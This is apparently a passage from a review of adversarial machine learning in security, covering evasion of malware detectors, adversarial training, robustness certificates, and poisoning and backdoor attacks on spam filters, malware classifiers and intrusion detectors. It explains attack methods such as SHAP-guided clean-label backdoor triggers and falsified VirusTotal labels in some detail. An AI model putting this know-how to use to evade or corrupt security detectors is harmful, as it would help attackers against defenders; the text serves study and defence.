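Adversarial training can work very well against the attack used in training. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) reports that earlier researchers used it on detectors that read raw bytes and cut the success rate of attacks from 90% to 5%. Results are less consistent when the attacker uses a method that was not in the training.

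McFadden and colleagues built a new kind of automated attacker that learns by trial and error which pieces of benign code to add to malware to disguise it. They tested it on the same 224,965 Android apps that Herzog and colleagues used. When trained on a surrogate with the same design and features as the target, it disguised 96.6% of malware from ordinary detectors within 20 attempts, with access only to the target's verdicts.

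To harden a detector, the researchers trained a new attacker against it, added all the successful disguises to the training data and retrained the detector. They did this 15 times. They then attacked the hardened detector with full knowledge of how it worked, using either the learning attacker or an older one that picks whichever piece of code looks most useful at each step. Each succeeded less than 17% of the time. A detector trained on the older attacker's disguises instead was more than five times as vulnerable to the learning attacker.

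McFadden and colleagues attribute this result to the variety of disguises that the learning attacker produces during its own training. Training on a strong attack also protected against a weaker one, which is encouraging for defenders. However, both attackers chose from the same collection of code. The protection shrank as the researchers gave the attacker more pieces of code that the defender had not used in training.

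Li and colleagues compared two attacks that differ much more. Their detector converts each Windows program into an image and classifies the image. One attack uses full knowledge of the model to slightly change the brightness of every pixel. The other changes the program itself while keeping it working, and uses only the detector's score. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against malware that the detector had caught.

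| Training | Attack on the picture | Attack on the program |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 13% |
| Attacks on the picture | About 9% | No consistent improvement |
| Attacks on the program | 100% | 3–5% |

The 9% figure is for the best version at a false positive rate of 2%, when the defender had trained on pixel changes as large as the attacker's. When the attacker's changes were four times as large as those in training, the same method let 70% through. Gmail's file-type model had failed in a similar way when attackers changed more bytes than its training had allowed for.

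The more serious of the two failures to transfer is that training on attacks on the picture, the standard method for images, gave no dependable protection against altered programs that still worked. The other failure leaves a detector vulnerable to attacks on the picture. A company might accept that, because such an attack changes every pixel independently and the result need not correspond to a program anyone could build.

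The choice of model may also be a defence. The attack on programs in the top row succeeded 13% of the time against Li and colleagues' detector, but more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes. Li and colleagues think their detector resisted it because small, local changes to a program barely affect the overall picture. If so, the choice of model did more than adversarial training, which only reduced the rate from 13% to 3–5%. The test sets were small, though, with between 54 and 541 files for each month and threshold, because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine of their models had caught.

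*Phantomware* (2026) argues that adversarial training mostly exposes a detector to particular evasion behaviours. It proposes training on a broader range of artificial variants, so that the detector learns what malware has in common.

### Cheaper defences and other layers

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi looked for a defence that a company could afford to run on millions of files a day. Their detector classifies each file ten times, with random parts of the neural network switched off. If the ten results differ, it gives more weight to a second model that uses simpler features, such as how often each byte value occurs. It also rounds the features of uncertain files more coarsely, so that small changes are more likely to disappear.

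The researchers trained their classifiers on Windows programs from 2017 and 2018 in the older EMBER collection and tested them on programs from 2019. The attacker knew the model and the defence.

| Detector | Average success rate of attacks | Ordinary malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.3% | 93.0% |
| Low-cost defence | 34.4% | 93.0% |
| Adversarial training | 28.6% | 91.8% |

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi report that their defence needs 1.76 times as much computing as an undefended detector, compared with 10 times for adversarial training. This comparison is misleading because they apply the larger figure to checking each file, but in the source they cite for it, adversarial training makes training take 8–12 times longer. A hardened network should take no longer to check a file than an ordinary one of the same size, so adversarial training may be more robust than their defence and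 also need less computing to run.

Most of their attacks also changed features instead of programs. A separate test with more realistic attacks succeeded 24.9% of the time, but it checked the structure of the altered files, not whether the malware still ran. The false positive rate is a bigger obstacle. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi report 91.0% accuracy, which they define as the share of benign files classified correctly. The false positive rate is therefore 9%, or about 90,000 false alarms a day at the company with a million files.

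A company can also rely on other layers to catch what a fooled model misses. Ponte and colleagues tested how well this works in their layered Windows detector, whose models had not been trained on attacks. They built 37 versions of the detector using about 100,000 programs and set each to a false positive rate of about 1%. They disguised 700 malicious files by adding content that never runs, and counted an attack as successful if any of several disguises got a file past the detector.

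The evaluation covered four attackers. One had only a surrogate model, and another also knew the signatures. A third had a copy of the model that examines file contents, and the fourth had both that copy and the signatures. Attacks transferred better to the complete system as the attacker's knowledge increased. The slow version described earlier was the most robust against almost every attacker.

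To save time, Ponte and colleagues trained some versions of the last layer, which judges a program's behaviour, only on programs that were hard for the earlier layers to classify. In the most extreme case, this cut the training data from 67,611 behaviour reports to 3,373. The system still caught about 96% of ordinary malware, but the last layer stopped almost none of the disguised files that got past the first two. It had been trained on the hard cases among ordinary files, and a well-disguised file looks like an easy case.

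These results probably overstate how robust the systems are. The researchers did not attack the behaviour model directly, and they prepared their attacks on the earlier layers without testing them repeatedly on the whole system, which would have taken too long.

### What a robustness certificate promises

Adversarial training gives evidence about attacks that someone has tried, while a certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack within a stated limit. For an input *x*, the certificate specifies a radius *r* such that the model's answer is the same for every *x*′ less than *r* away from *x*, however the attacker finds *x*′.

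One way to get a certificate is to calculate the range of values that each layer of a neural network could produce, as Chen and colleagues did for PDF files. This becomes slow and memory-hungry for large networks. Randomized smoothing works with almost any model. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, asks the model to classify each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. With two classes, the radius is

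*r* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where σ is the amount of noise, *p* is a cautious estimate of the winning answer's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies get the same answer, the radius is 0.64. If 99% do, it is 1.16. More noise can give a larger radius but also makes the input harder to classify. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* notes that an earlier attempt to use smoothing on Windows malware made the detector significantly less accurate.

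Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates do not yet make models secure, mainly because a certificate does not show whether the model's answer is correct. A detector that called every file benign would receive a certificate of unlimited size for each one. More realistically, an attacker may disguise malware so well that the detector confidently accepts it. The certificate then guarantees only that small further changes won't cause the detector to flag the malware.

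Cullen and colleagues also point out that a certificate depends on how the defender measures distance. Suppose a detector uses the 2,568 features of EMBER2024 and has a certificate of radius 1, measured as ordinary straight-line distance. An attacker who changes only one feature must change it by at least 1 to escape the guarantee, but one who can change them all needs to change each by only about 0.02, because the small changes add up. Anyone who can see the certificates can also use them to search for attacks more efficiently, they add. They worry that companies will read "guaranteed" as "secure" and neglect other protection.

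Cullen and colleagues accept the reply that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think certificates are likely to create false confidence. That risk justifies describing certificates carefully, but it is a weak reason not to use them. A company can also keep its certificates private, as it can with its scores.

A stronger reply to their main point is that a company can test a detector on files whose true labels it knows, and count only the malware that the detector both catches and certifies. A detector that calls everything benign would score zero. The test shows what share of similar malware an attacker could not disguise within the stated limit, though it cannot establish whether a new file is malicious.

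The remaining criticism, about the choice of limit, is the hardest to answer for malware. Attackers can add megabytes to a program, so a guarantee that covers only small numerical changes is of little use against them. Monotone detectors suit the problem better because their guarantee covers any amount of added content. Cullen and colleagues also mention certificates based on edit distance, the number of items inserted, deleted or replaced in a sequence. These guarantees cover changes that malware authors make, but only those of the stated kind or within the stated limit.

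### Ageing and deliberate evasion

Detectors also get worse when nobody is attacking them, because software changes, which researchers call concept drift. In Li and colleagues' data from 2024, 27% to 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. In McFadden and colleagues' main Android data, detectors misclassified 63.8% of the malware from 2022 before anyone disguised it.

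Published attack success rates usually leave this loss out, since they count only malware that the detector would otherwise have caught. If a detector catches a share *d* of current malware and an attack disguises a share *a* of that, then

share of malware still caught = *d*(1 − *a*).

Suppose a new detector catches 90% of malware, and a year later it catches 70% of the malware then in circulation. If an attack disguises 20% of the malware it still catches, its detection rate falls to 56%. Ageing has lowered the rate by 20 percentage points and evasion by 14, but a study of the attack alone would report only the 20% success rate.

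Researchers have to design their experiments to separate the effects of deliberate evasion from those of ageing. Pierazzi and colleagues mixed apps from different dates in their training and test data, so ageing could not explain why the detectors failed. In practice the two overlap. A malware author may rewrite a program to add a function, to avoid detection, or both, and the defender sees only that the program has changed.

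Updating a malware detector with labels for selected new apps, a common way to keep it current, can undo adversarial training. When McFadden and colleagues updated adversarially trained detectors this way, detection of ordinary malware recovered, but the detectors became easier to fool. The detectors kept both their accuracy and their robustness when the researchers also added disguised versions of the new malware at each update, so hardening has to be repeated as detectors are updated.

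Li and colleagues found a faster way to update the classifier. Each monthly update used the original training data and 500 labelled files from the latest month. Disguising only the new malware reduced the success rate of the attack on programs to 5%, and the update took about 45 minutes. Disguising the old malware as well reduced the success rate only slightly further, to 3%, but the update took 18.4 hours and lowered detection of ordinary malware by 32–44%.

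Even the less demanding method needs new, correctly labelled files every month. Many of those files come from outside the company, which gives attackers a chance to influence what the detector learns.

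## Corrupted training data in spam filters and malware classifiers

Spam filters learn from incoming mail, which anyone can send. Malware classifiers need more examples than one company can easily collect. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) puts the number at tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and notes that benign software is especially hard to cover because it is so varied. Security companies therefore often get files from sharing services such as VirusTotal, where any user can upload a program and antivirus products supply the label.

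Some poisoning attacks aim to cause so many false alarms that the owner turns the detector off. Others make the detector misclassify one chosen item, and still others create a backdoor that lets through any malware carrying a trigger.

### How a few messages change a word's score

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0, typical of legitimate mail, to 1, typical of spam. Let *N*ₛ and *N*ₕ be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training mail, and *N*ₛ(*w*) and *N*ₕ(*w*) the numbers of those that contain the word *w*. The word's raw score is

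*P*(*w*) = (*N*ₛ(*w*)/*N*ₛ) / (*N*ₛ(*w*)/*N*ₛ + *N*ₕ(*w*)/*N*ₕ).

The filter moves the scores of words it has rarely seen towards a preset value. It then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. By default, it labels messages scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and those in between as "unsure".

Suppose a builder's filter has learned from 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones. An attacker then sends ten messages, each containing all the words below, and the filter learns from them as spam. The counts are invented, and the scores are raw.

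| Word | Spam containing it | Legitimate mail containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 10 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| invoice | 5 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| scaffolding | 0 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| a new supplier's name | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

Ten messages are about 1% of the training mail. They hardly change how the filter treats common words, but they make it treat rare words it had seen only in legitimate mail as signs of spam. Careful labelling would not have prevented this, because the ten messages really are spam.

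### Disabling the filter or blocking one message

Nelson and colleagues' first attack puts as many words as possible into each message, so that almost any legitimate email will contain some of them. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the emails of the energy company Enron. After they added 101 attack messages containing 90,000 words common in online discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A user who loses that much real mail to the spam folder may well switch the filter off, and will then see all the spam. Using words from an English dictionary worked less well because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

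At 204 messages, or 2% of the training mail, this attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. An administrator who checked message lengths would almost certainly notice it.

The second attack needs fewer words because it aims to block one expected message. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who tries to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a customer by sending the customer spam that mentions the competitor's name, products and staff. They tested this attack on 20 target messages, with a filter trained on 5,000 messages. An attacker who sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words in the target changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper gives 300 messages as 16% of the training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) With 100 messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

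Wrong guesses do little to weaken the attack. When a word appears in the attack, its score usually rises a lot, while the scores of the target's other words fall only slightly.

### Two defences for the spam filter

The first defence, called Reject On Negative Impact, tests each message before the filter learns from it. It trains small filters with and without the message, compares their verdicts on 50 other messages, and rejects the message if it causes many more errors. In a preliminary test, this caught every message from the first attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the second attack, which targets an email that has not arrived yet and so cannot be among the 50. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) described already doing something similar by intuition when training a filter by hand.

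The second defence resets the filter's thresholds. If an attack raises the scores of all messages, spam should still score higher than legitimate mail, and new thresholds might separate the two again. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the mail and used the other half to choose the thresholds. The filter then stopped marking legitimate mail as spam. But even when the attack made up only 1% of the training mail, the filter marked almost all real spam as unsure, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

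### Backdoors in correctly labelled files

Severi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who has no control over the labels could put a backdoor in a malware classifier. Suppose an unusual combination of features occurs in two benign and two malicious training files, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart. An attacker uploads 60 harmless programs that share the combination, and antivirus products correctly label them benign. Since 62 of the 64 files with the combination are now benign, the model can learn to treat it as evidence that a file is safe. If the attacker later builds the same combination into malware, the model may classify the malware as benign. Correct labels don't prevent this attack because the attacker skews the training data by choosing which files to contribute.

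A trigger works only if it uses features that strongly influence the model. The researchers found these features with SHAP, a method that developers use to explain a model's decisions. It divides a file's score into contributions from individual features, some towards "malicious" and others towards "benign". Adding these up over many files shows which features matter most and where the model has little evidence either way. The attacker can run this analysis on a surrogate model.

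The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. For the first, they chose each value separately for its effect, which soon produces a combination that no real program has. For the second, they copied a combination already found in real benign programs so that the poisoned files would blend in.

They tested both on EMBER, which has 600,000 training files and 2,351 features. The table shows results for a boosted-tree detector when 6,000 of the training files, or 1%, were poisoned. It includes only malware that the detector caught before the attack, so the detection rate starts at 100%.

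| What the attacker could change | Kind of trigger | Malware with the trigger still caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any 8 features | Chosen for effect | Under 3% |
| 17 features that are practical to edit | Chosen for effect | 56–59% |
| 17 features that are practical to edit | Copied from benign programs | 83% |

In the first case, poisoning 0.25% of the training files let through more than half of the malware carrying the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so a normal test before release would not reveal the backdoor.

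The lower rows are better evidence of the danger in practice. Most of EMBER's features are scrambled summaries of a file's contents, which an attacker cannot easily set to a chosen value. The researchers ran samples of the altered programs in an isolated environment, where the benign ones always kept their correct label but only 61–66% of the malware still behaved maliciously. An attacker with a surrogate model, a fifth of the training data and the trigger that blends in reduced detection of triggered malware by about 11% at a poisoning rate of 1% and about 40% at 4%. On EMBER, a 4% rate would require the attacker to upload 24,000 programs and the company to collect and use all of them.

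Other file formats were vulnerable too. With 1.5% of its training files poisoned, a PDF detector caught 21% of malicious files that carried the trigger. An Android detector caught 43% of such files when 2% of its training files were poisoned.

### Finding the poisoned files

Severi and colleagues tried three existing methods of finding poisoned files before training. The best, an isolation forest, picks out files that are easy to separate from the rest. When the trigger had been chosen for effect, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files, and the classifier again detected more than 99% of triggered malware. It also removed between 11,000 and 15,000 clean files. When the trigger copied a combination found in real benign programs, the same method found only about 200 of the 6,000 poisoned files, and the other two methods did not isolate them either.

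Under realistic limits, the more effective trigger was easy to detect, and the trigger that blended in let only 17% of the malware through. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, but the isolation forest worked only after the researchers had reduced the data to the 32 most important features. With all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

Defences borrowed from image recognition often fit security data badly. Many of them examine the inner layers of a neural network, but many malware detectors use decision trees, which have no such layers. Other defences need examples known to be uncorrupted. These are harder to get for malware than for images because checking a program takes an expert, while most people can easily check a picture.

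*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that needs no trusted data, which two of the researchers behind the backdoor attack helped develop. The defender groups the benign training files by their most important features and assumes that the largest group is clean. The defender trains a model on that group and all the malware, adds the groups on which the model makes the smallest errors, retrains, and repeats. Poisoned files tend to be left until late because the model has not learned the trigger, so the defender stops once 80% of the groups are in the training data and discards the rest.

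On a tenth of the EMBER data, with 4% of the files poisoned, this defence cut the attack's success rate from 98.67% to 6.22%. With 2% poisoned, it cut the rate only from 59% to 21%, although a more selective way of discarding groups brought that down to 6%. The false positive rate was about 2%, or some 20,000 false alarms a day at the company with a million files. The team also tried keeping the suspicious files and overwriting their most important features, which lowered the false positive rate to about 1.65%. But with 2% of the files poisoned, the attack succeeded 68% of the time, more often than with no defence.

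These tests used attacks designed before the defence existed. The team acknowledges that an adaptive attacker could mix important and unimportant features in the trigger to stop the poisoned files from grouping together, though this would probably make the trigger less effective.

A company that buys a finished model may have no training data to clean. For this case, *PBP* (2024) fine-tunes the trained malware classifier on a smaller set of files to try to remove the backdoor while keeping the rest of what the model has learned. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against poisoned examples that look normal. This conclusion is based on research from 2021 and 2022, so it provides little evidence about newer methods built for malware.

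### Attackers who influence the labels

The backdoor research assumed that attackers cannot control labels. Two recent studies challenge this assumption by exploiting the fact that antivirus products often recognise malware by a short pattern, while machine-learning detectors usually combine many features. A small change to a file can therefore alter its VirusTotal label while barely changing the features the detector uses.

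In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) added small fragments of known malware to harmless Android apps. The fragments did nothing when the apps ran, and common detectors ignored the part of the app that held them, but an average of 20 antivirus products flagged each altered app. A detector trained on these apps with the antivirus verdicts as labels would learn to associate benign features with malware.

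The researchers say that poisoning 1% of the training data can seriously damage a detector, but their larger experiment gives only limited support for this. The experiment used about 40,000 apps and three classifiers that shared one set of features. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a neural network's detection rate fell from 54.9% to 43.3%. The rate for boosted trees fell from 85.2% to 83.9%, a drop smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

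Targeting one app took much less poisoned data. Five slightly altered copies of TikTok, labelled as malware, were added to the training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, most of the resulting detectors classified the real TikTok as malicious. The result was less consistent at 0.1%, where a linear classifier never made the mistake, even with 1,000 copies. An attacker could use this method to damage a competitor's reputation, or a government could use it to suppress an app.

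Lan and colleagues also tried a defence that compares each training file with its nearest neighbours. It did not reliably protect TikTok, because the altered copies lay close together and so had neighbours with the same false labels. It also made some of the detectors worse at finding ordinary malware.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, extended the idea to Windows programs and to both kinds of false label. They labelled files with 13 antivirus products and trained eight detectors of different designs on about 70% of 241,000 programs, keeping the rest for validation and testing. For each of 60 targets, half of them malware, they added up to 100 altered copies with false labels.

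| Altered copies of each target | Share of all training data | Targets misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22% | 56% |
| 25 | 0.96% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.71% | 92% |

The researchers emphasise a smaller figure, 0.06% of the training data for each target, which is reasonable for an attacker with a single target. When they attacked one malicious program and one benign program separately at this rate, all eight detectors misclassified both, and performance on other files barely changed. Six defences that look for unusual training data, or limit its influence, still left at least 82% of the targets misclassified on average.

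Results were more mixed on VirusTotal itself. Thirty altered benign programs went from no detections to an average of 25.9, enough for most dataset builders to label them malicious. Thirty altered malicious programs fell from an average of 52.4 detections to 29.4, which would still clearly label them as malware. The attack can therefore get benign software labelled malicious in practice, but the researchers have not shown that it can get malware labelled benign on VirusTotal.

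Yang and colleagues also assumed that the victim would collect all the altered copies and train on them. A company that removed near-duplicates would probably discard many of these copies, since the attack depends on putting many similar files into the training data. They recommend limiting the number or weight of similar files, recording where each file came from, and doing extra checks on files whose labels change suddenly or on which antivirus products disagree. They did not test how well these measures work.

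### Whether anyone has poisoned a deployed product

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker changing the decisions of a deployed security product by poisoning its training data. The closest is a 2020 incident on VirusTotal, which AVID (2023) classifies as poisoning. AVID credits the report to McAfee's threat research team, which investigated an unusual rise in samples of one ransomware family. The samples all had the same compile time, and the team found someone had used software to generate variants of a single original file. Some of the variants could not run, but antivirus products still classified them as that ransomware.

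The record is good evidence that someone put misleading files into a shared collection and that security products gave some of them a doubtful label, but it is weak evidence of successful poisoning. It doesn't identify any model that trained on the files or any detector that became less accurate. It also doesn't establish who uploaded the files or why, and a person testing a tool for disguising malware could have left the same traces.

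Data poisoning is better documented outside security. MITRE lists the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users worked together to feed it racist language, and it began to repeat such language to other people unprompted. The damage was easy to see because Tay's replies were public. A backdoor in a malware detector would be much harder to notice, because it affects only files with the trigger and the vendor's training data is usually secret.

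The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only modest evidence that attackers don't do this. Researchers have shown separately that false labels can get onto VirusTotal and that a detector trained on such labels makes the mistakes an attacker intends, but they have not shown that a vendor's own checks would let the files through. Testing that from outside could mean corrupting data that real products use, which is partly why Lan and colleagues simulated their poisoning. A vendor could investigate without that risk by retraining its detector with a suspicious batch of uploads removed and comparing the two versions.

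## Network intrusion detectors and the realism of laboratory attacks

A malware author can rewrite a whole file before a detector sees it. A network attacker has less freedom, because the detector's record of the connection also includes the victim's replies. Many experiments on network intrusion detectors ignore this limit and let the attacker change any number in the record. Detectors often fail badly in these experiments, but the altered records may describe traffic that nobody could send.

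### What an attacker can change in a flow

A flow summarises the packets of data that two computers exchange. It typically includes the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction, according to Morla's *Ten AI Stepping Stones for Cybersecurity* (2019). Other features describe the flow's duration, the gaps between packets and the flags that open and close a connection. CICFlowMeter, a program that researchers have used to build several popular datasets, computes about 80 features for each flow, according to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025).

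In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) counted 42 of 82 features as under the attacker's control. Zaro's rule is that attackers decide what their own computers send and when, but not how the victim responds or how the protocol structures the exchange.

| Features | Can the attacker change them? |
|---|---|
| Number, size and timing of the packets the attacker sends | Yes, if the attack still works |
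| Duration and overall rates | Yes, but only by changing the packets |
| Number and size of the victim's replies | Not directly |
| Protocol, connection flags and similar settings | Not freely, because the connection may fail |

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) adds a category for statistics that cover many flows, which an attacker can influence only by repeating the same behaviour.

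Features also depend on one another. Suppose an attacker sends 20 packets over 2 seconds, so the record shows a rate of 10 packets per second. An attack in the feature space might lower the rate to 5 and leave the other features unchanged, but no real traffic could contain 20 packets in 2 seconds at that rate. A real attacker could lower the rate to 5 by spreading the packets over 4 seconds, but this would double the duration and the average gap between packets, and the detector might react to either change.

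Slowing down can also weaken the attack. Someone guessing passwords can wait longer between attempts, but a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server has to be fast.

### A comparison of three detectors

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, June 2026) compared three kinds of model on ACI-IoT-2023, a collection of 1.23 million network flows from internet-connected devices. The models used 30 features to classify each flow as benign or as one of 11 kinds of attack. One was a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 or 200 decision trees. The other two were neural networks, labelled a CNN and an LSTM. These names are misleading because the CNN has no convolutional layers and the LSTM, a design meant for sequences, received each flow as a single step.

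The researchers let the attacker shift each feature by up to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 standard deviations. One attack took a single step in the direction that most increased the model's error, and a stronger one took 40 smaller steps. Both were white-box attacks on the neural networks. A forest has no gradient to follow, so the researchers tested it with a transfer attack, using flows they had altered to fool the CNN. The table shows accuracy on the 246,283 test flows.

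| Attack | Largest shift | CNN | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| One step | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| One step | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| One step | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| 40 steps | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| 40 steps | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| 40 steps | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The forest was the most accurate model on unaltered traffic but lost 73 percentage points of accuracy after the smallest change. Raj and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness are inversely related, and call this the "False Champion Problem". They blame the sharp thresholds in decision trees, where a tiny change can send a flow down a different branch. They recommend the CNN for production use.

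Three models are too few to establish an inverse relation, especially when their accuracies on unaltered traffic are within one percentage point of each other. The pattern also holds only for the smallest shift. In all four tests with larger shifts, the LSTM did slightly better than the CNN, although it was also more accurate before the attack.

The researchers also measured each kind of attack separately, using F1. If precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, then

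F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a detector catches 90% of scans but only half of its scan alarms are correct, its F1 score is 0.64. The score is near 1 only when both percentages are high.

F1 fell by up to 78% for reconnaissance, in which an attacker scans a network for computers and weaknesses. Under similar conditions, it fell by only 0.04% for brute-force attacks, in which an attacker repeatedly guesses passwords. Raj and colleagues advise against relying on any of the three models to detect reconnaissance without adversarial training. They explain the gap with a robustness score that was below 1.5 for reconnaissance and above 8 for brute force. But they calculate this score as the average distance between flows of the same kind, without using a detector, so it cannot measure how close those flows are to fooling one.

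### Whether anyone could send the altered traffic

Raj and colleagues concede that their attacks produce "broken network packet samples". They argue that the shifts are small enough for an attacker to imitate, but they did not limit their attacks to features that an attacker controls.

Their 30 features include each flow's identifier and recording time. An attacker can choose when to attack but can't change the defender's clock. These two features may also help to explain the forest's near-perfect accuracy. If the laboratory ran each attack during a particular period, a model could learn to recognise attacks by their timing, and a small change in the recorded time could then be enough to make it misclassify them. The researchers did not test the forest without these features.

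They also altered the benign flows, which a real attacker has no reason to do and usually cannot do. Accuracy under attack therefore combines missed attacks with false alarms about traffic that nobody would have altered. The forest's result is also strange because benign flows made up 26.9% of the test set, so a detector that called everything benign would score 26.9%, almost exactly what the forest scored under most of the attacks. Its overall F1 of about 0.11 is consistent with this explanation. If the forest did call everything benign, it missed every attack but classified all the benign traffic correctly, whereas Raj and colleagues write that it also failed on benign traffic.

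Zaro got nearly the opposite result. It used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset, and left out identifiers and timestamps. The attacker could change only the 42 controllable features of malicious flows, and each detector had a false positive rate of about 1%. A random forest still caught 99.8% of the altered attacks when typical features could change about fivefold. When they could change by at most about a factor of two, the least robust of the four detectors, a convolutional network, caught 90.9%. An exact search for the best disguise within the allowed limits confirmed the scores of the tree-based detectors.

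The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which model is better, but they do show that a forest's sharp drop in performance in one experiment is poor evidence about forests in general. Zaro's attacks are more realistic but still change numerical features instead of the packets themselves.

A detector's measured robustness also depends on the attack used to test it. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested boosted trees on HIKARI-2021, a dataset of encrypted traffic. Averaged over shifts of up to 0.3 standard deviations, accuracy was 99.7% under one black-box attack and 43.8% under another. The first attack nudges each feature slightly to see whether the score moves. A tree's score is flat between thresholds, so these nudges usually have no effect on it and the attack ends up making almost random changes. The second attack tries larger random changes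 and keeps those that help. A high robustness score may therefore mean only that the attack was weak. A low score may depend on impossible traffic, since both attacks could change any feature and Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that some of the altered records could not come from a real flow.

The threat is real because some attacks work on actual traffic, although many published success rates come from attacks that nobody could carry out. Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, cite earlier work by Han and others, who altered the traffic itself and reported evasion rates above 97%. Their defence reduced this to 50%. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes another method, PANDA, which turns packets into an image that can be converted back. An attacker can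 alter the image to fool a surrogate model and then recover a valid sequence of packets.

### Whether the datasets resemble real networks

A detector's accuracy before the attack may be misleading too. Users of the original CIC-IDS2017 dataset and its 2018 successor found duplicated packets, wrongly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and labelling errors, and other researchers later released repaired versions. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) reports that one attack in the 2017 data was implemented incorrectly and that CICFlowMeter's developers had misunderstood TCP. It adds that HIKARI-2021, produced with a different program, also has features that harm models trained on it.

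The repaired datasets and tools still have problems. Zaro removed 384,774 of the 2.1 million flows in the corrected 2017 data because they were duplicates or because identical flows had different labels. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that the repaired CICFlowMeter still lacks a standard time limit, which ordinary network equipment uses to close the record of a long connection and start another. The same download could therefore produce different features in the laboratory and on a company's network. According to *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), flaws in the popular datasets are associated with poor performance in real use.

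*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) shows how easy laboratory attacks can be to detect. It re-examines Kitsune, a detector that uses 115 features and 13 small neural networks to learn what normal traffic looks like. Kitsune's developers had tested it on a simulated outbreak of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. The paper compares Kitsune with a simple rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows and flagged unusual counts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets, compared with 88.2% for Kitsune.

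The simple rule won because the simulated attack was easy to spot. When the attack began, packet numbers changed sharply and all benign activity seemed to stop. Arp and colleagues argue that without a simple method for comparison, nobody can tell whether a complicated detector is worth having. They do not suggest that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, where the attack would be a tiny part of the traffic.

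They also looked for ten common flaws in 30 papers from leading security conferences, four of them about network intrusion. Two reviewers assessed each paper. Every paper had three or more of the flaws, at least in part. In 90% of the papers, the data did not represent the real problem well, and 73% used information that would not be available in practice, such as data from the future. More than half had an unsuitable model of the attacker, tested only in a laboratory or used misleading performance measures. The papers discussed only 22% of these flaws.

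Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers as representative examples, so the percentages are not precise estimates for the whole field. But when they contacted 135 of the researchers whose work they had criticised, all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the flaws.

### Defences and adaptive attackers

Soltani and colleagues built a detector with two layers. The first layer combines seven kinds of classifier, trained partly on altered attacks. If it classifies a flow as benign, a neural network trained only on benign traffic checks whether the flow looks normal. The table compares the detector's F1, out of 100, with that of the best single classifier, which had no special training.

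| Dataset | Traffic | Two-layer defence | Best single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Unaltered | 84.2 | 80.1 |
| NSL-KDD | Both kinds of attack | 84.6 | 81.3 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Unaltered | 73.6 | 81.5 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Both kinds of attack | 78.6 | 82.9 |

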